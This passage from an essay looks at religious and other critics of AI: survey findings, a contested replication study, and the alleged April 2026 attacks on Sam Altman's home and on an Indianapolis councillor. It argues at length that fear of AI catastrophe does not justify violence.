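American Protestants share some of the religious critics' worries, but they tend to be more practical. In September 2025, Lifeway Research, an evangelical polling organisation, surveyed 1,200 Protestant churchgoers online and 1,003 pastors by phone. Christianity Daily reports that 61% of the churchgoers were concerned about AI's role in Christianity. Of the churchgoers, 44% supported pastors using AI to help prepare sermons and 43% opposed it.

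The pastors surveyed worried most about accuracy. According to Religion Unplugged's *Young Urban Pastors More Likely To Use AI*, 81% thought it was hard to make sure that AI tools use only reliable sources, and 76% said the programming may contain biases. Another 55% were concerned that God has always shared his word through people and AI is not a person. Better software could remove much of the worry about sources, but it would not remove this last concern, which resembles Patriarch Daniel's argument about prayer.

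Some believers already ask AI for guidance that their leaders think should come from people. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026), a total of 695 Americans across two studies answered the question "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" More religious participants said they did so more often. This seems to be mainly because they seek moral advice from more sources in general, such as friends and family. They were also more willing to regard chatbots as an authority on moral questions. These findings support Rabbi Chuta's fear that AI will compete with rabbis, and suggest that religious habits may help it do so.

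### Thinking about God

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright report eight experiments, with 2,462 participants, testing whether religious thoughts make people more willing to take a machine's advice. They prompted some participants to think about God, then compared how willing people were to consider recommendations from AI rather than from a human. The choices ranged from films and food to mutual funds and dental treatment.

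People who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider the AI's recommendation. Karataş and Cutright argue that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. The researchers also tested whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious, as God does, and found no support for this. Data on 53,563 people in 21 countries who could use automated financial advisers were consistent with the main result.

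Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the five online experiments. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a database of replications, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four, none statistically different from zero. Even a correlation of 0.03 would mean that thinking about God accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in people's answers.

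Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not tell why their results differed. In *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), Karataş and Cutright give two possible reasons: how well participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Either could matter, but an effect that disappears when careful researchers repeat the procedure is a poor basis for claims about believers in general. Zheng and colleagues' result does not depend on this effect, because they asked people about their usual religious life instead of prompting them to think about God.

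AI could also weaken religious belief. In an experiment in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people read about advances either in AI or in other sciences, and those who read about AI then reported weaker religious conviction. If using AI makes people less religious, surveys will find that religious people are warier of it even if their faith did not cause this.

Surveys provide even less evidence about most of the traditions whose critics have written about AI. Zheng and colleagues had only four Muslims and four Jews in each of their two studies. In a poll the size of AP-NORC's, a group that makes up 1% of the population would account for about 21 respondents, and results for that group would have a margin of error of at least 21 percentage points. To learn whether Orthodox Christians share Kingsnorth's fears, or how many Muslims would support a halt, researchers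 would need much larger samples of each group. They would also have to ask about superintelligence specifically, and whether people would still object if it were safe.

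## The attacks of April 2026 and how critics of AI answered them

In April 2026, police in the United States and Italy investigated three cases in which someone had allegedly used violence, or prepared others to use it, because of AI or technology in general. Most people who fear AI do nothing more drastic than sign a statement, but the cases raise the question of why critics who expect a catastrophe should not use force to prevent it.

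### What happened and what the courts have decided

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an outside gate, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Altman was not hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of travelling there to kill him. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, also alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that Moreno-Gama then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that court documents describe writings in which he warned that AI would cause human extinction.

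The federal charges carry up to 20 years in prison for attempted destruction of property with explosives and up to 10 for possession of an unregistered firearm. In state court, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer, Diamond Ward, accused prosecutors of exploiting his mental illness "by turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). In June, police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf and might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

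At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

Two days after the firebombing, two people in a car allegedly shot at Altman's house. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (2026) that it was unclear whether they were aiming at Altman, so the shooting may have had nothing to do with AI.

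The Indianapolis attack came first, on 6 April. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside but were not hurt. Mirror Indy (2026), a local news site, reports that the week before, city officials had approved zoning for a data centre in his district that he supported and many constituents opposed. Opposition to such projects had been widespread in the area but never violent, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). Police had not identified a suspect when CBS News covered the shooting that month.

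Police in Rome arrested a man in his mid-twenties on 3 April. He ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and allegedly used it to encourage attacks inspired by Ted Kaczynski, according to *War Against Technology* (2026) by Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath. The charges were terrorist training and glorifying crimes, according to Particle.news' *Italy Detains Teramo Man Accused of Posting Bomb and 3D‑Printed Gun Guides*. Investigators did not accuse him of carrying out an attack.

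As far as press reports show, no court had convicted anyone in these cases by December 2026, so the motives are also allegations. The San Francisco suspect reportedly feared extinction, the Rome suspect reportedly wanted to destroy technological society, and the Indianapolis note contained an objection to data centres but no reason for it. A treaty against superintelligence would address the fear of extinction, but towns could still get data centres they did not want, and industrial society would continue.

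### Three kinds of grievance and the accountability gap

In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Lubrano explains that anti-technology extremists see technology as a threat to people's material, ontological and existential security. A material grievance concerns issues such as jobs, exploitation and inequality. An ontological grievance concerns what people are, and includes the loss of meaning, identity or control over their own lives. An existential grievance is the belief that technology threatens the survival of humanity, nature or civilisation. People can hold all of these grievances without being extremists, and most critics of AI hold at least one.

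Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, describes an "accountability gap", in which AI contributes to a serious harm but nobody can identify the person who caused it. Suppose software rejects a disabled woman's claim for benefits. The official who sent the rejection letter did not make the decision, the engineers had never heard of her, and the minister who bought the system did not know how it would treat her case. She has a real grievance but nobody to hold responsible. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people angry about such harms may turn on whoever is visible, such as a chief executive, or on a building.

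Most of the critics whose arguments are best known blame a system rather than particular people.

| Critics | Main kind of grievance | What they blame |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Existential | Training methods and the race to build superintelligence |
| Marxists | Material | Private ownership and competition |
| Leo XIV | Material and ontological | The technocratic paradigm and those who choose to follow it |
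| Kingsnorth | Ontological | The Machine and a spirit behind it |
| Gur rabbis | Ontological | The evil inclination, which each user can resist |
| Kaczynski | Ontological and existential | Competition between self-propagating systems |

Leo comes closest to naming people, since he wants someone to answer for every decision an AI system makes. Muslim scholars who treat power as a trust from God also hold individual executives responsible. But the harshest language about individuals comes from Peter Thiel, a defender of the technology, in his lectures on the Antichrist.

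Whether critics blame a system or a person does not determine whether they turn violent. Kaczynski blamed a system and murdered three people. Lubrano writes that such violence targets people to spread a message and infrastructure to bring the system down. Critics who blame a named official can instead sue or vote the official out. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that voters in a town of 12,000 near St Louis removed every council member up for re-election after the council approved a data centre.

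The accountability gap fits the attack on Altman better than the one on Gibson. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Altman is "kind of the face of AI", so people may blame him for harms he did not personally cause. Gibson had publicly supported a particular project, so its opponents knew whom to vote against.

Both frameworks are theoretical. They sort grievances and suggest how these might lead to violence, but neither predicts who will become violent. Veilleux-Lepage did not test his framework against a representative set of cases, and Lubrano points out that nobody has compiled a full database of anti-technology attacks. He expects more sabotage and possibly more attacks on prominent people, but this forecast is only about the overall trend. Beliefs alone are a very poor guide to who will become violent. About 170 million American adults (64%) think AI is developing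 too fast, and almost none of them have attacked anyone.

### Why extinction would not justify an attack

The question of force is hardest for Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill all 8.3 billion people alive. They can't simply reply that an attack would probably achieve nothing, because even one chance in a million of saving everyone is worth 8,300 lives on average. Someone who counted only expected lives might think that this outweighed a murder. But an attack could also do harm, and the same arithmetic applies to it. If an attack removed one chance in 100,000 of a treaty that would have saved everyone, the expected loss would be 83,000 lives. For someone who reasons this way, the case against violence depends on whether an attack makes the catastrophe more likely.

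Yudkowsky and Soares's own premises suggest that violence would not prevent the disaster they fear. They believe that any group anywhere could cause it, and thousands of engineers in several countries know how to train advanced models. Killing one executive would leave all of them at work. An attack might delay one company, but its rivals would continue, and the company attacked would probably become more secretive.

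The halt they propose also depends on governments trusting one another and on voters supporting it, and an attack makes it easier for opponents to describe the whole movement as dangerous. Some historical evidence supports this worry. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly against governments or occupying powers, and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. However, campaigns to overthrow a dictator are an imperfect guide to arms treaties. The April attacks also had no obvious effect on Pew's measure of American concern about AI, and it is unknown whether they made any government less willing to negotiate.

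Yudkowsky and Soares cannot say that force is always wrong, because Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 essay for *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a ban. They can still consistently oppose attacks by individuals, just as people can support the police and oppose vigilantes. Unlike the targets of a lone attacker, countries under a treaty would know the rules in advance, all be bound by them and be able to avoid an airstrike by shutting the data centre down.

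To justify a killing, even someone who has given up on governments and finds that distinction unconvincing would need to be right about both the coming disaster and the effect of the attack. Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. In 2011, an eco-extremist network with no connection to him killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico, according to Lubrano. The killing prevented nothing, because the catastrophe some people had feared from nanotechnology never came.

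### Protesters, Marxists and religious critics

Protest groups have more modest aims, which makes their rejection of violence easier to defend. PauseAI, an international group that wants a halt to the most advanced AI, asks its supporters to protest peacefully and legally. Protect Martindale Brightwood, the neighbourhood group that opposed the Indianapolis data centre, condemned the shooting and said, "We will not allow violence to define this movement", as quoted by Mirror Indy. That position follows from the group's complaint that officials ignored the neighbourhood, since a councillor who changed his vote because someone shot at his son would not be listening to residents either.

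Marxists have an old argument against assassination. Leon Trotsky wrote in 1911 that capitalism does not depend on particular ministers, who can always be replaced, and that a lone attacker teaches workers to wait for a hero instead of organising. This argument follows closely from the view that competition would force out any executive who refused to pursue profit. It does not rule out all violence, and Trotsky himself later led an army. *Inhuman Power*, which calls for a communist revolution, would need a further argument to rule out force by a mass movement.

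Kaczynski's theory makes his own murders look pointless. If competition eliminates every organisation that shows restraint, killing a researcher changes nothing, because a rival will hire another. His murders did get his manifesto printed, but industrial society kept growing.

Many religious critics think an attack would be wrong even if it worked. Jacques Ellul rejected violence whatever its motive, and his sociology provides a second objection. Someone who kills because it seems the quickest way to get a result has let efficiency overrule moral scruples, which is how Ellul thought technique works.

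Leo XIV's premises are different but lead to a similar conclusion. He holds that human worth is infinite and unearned, so an AI executive has as much of it as anyone else. Catholic teaching does allow armed resistance to severe oppression, but only under strict conditions, including that people have exhausted every other means and have a well-founded hope of success. An attack on an executive meets neither condition while elections, courts and treaty talks remain open. Even if those facts changed, Thomas Aquinas's objection would still apply, because he held that a private person has no authority to kill even a wrongdoer.

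Kingsnorth thinks the enemy is a spirit, and the New Testament says that Christians' struggle is "not against flesh and blood". Killing a programmer would not harm a demon and, on Christian premises, might please it. But people who believed in demons have also been violent. European courts executed some 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft, many on the charge that they served the devil. Kingsnorth's answer to the attacks therefore depends on the command to love one's enemies as well as on his belief that the enemy is a spirit.

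### Treating criticism as extremism

After the first attack on his home, Altman wrote that people's fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez). Calmer language might help, but it is hard to warn people calmly that they may all die. Critics who give this warning honestly can reasonably keep giving it, provided they also make clear what people can lawfully do about the danger.

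U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the San Francisco case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Under American law, domestic terrorism must also involve a crime that endangers human life, so petitions and peaceful marches do not qualify.

Investigators can still watch people who have committed no crime. The FBI tapped Martin Luther King's phones in the 1960s, although he preached non-violence. If the authorities screened everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast, and wrongly flagged only one peaceful person in every thousand, they would have about 170,000 innocent suspects and very few attackers among them.

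Lubrano warns that treating critics as a security threat would support the extremists' claim that technology serves surveillance and control. He wants governments and companies to protect likely targets and break up violent networks, but also to talk with lawful critics, including radicals who want to dismantle the technological system peacefully. In his earlier analysis, he criticises a new American counter-terrorism strategy for prioritising far-left terrorism, because anarchists, the far right and people with no movement behind them have all carried out anti-technology attacks.

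His claim that repression would produce more violence is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it. The case for leaving peaceful critics alone does not depend on that claim, because they have a right to object to AI even if watching them would make executives safer.
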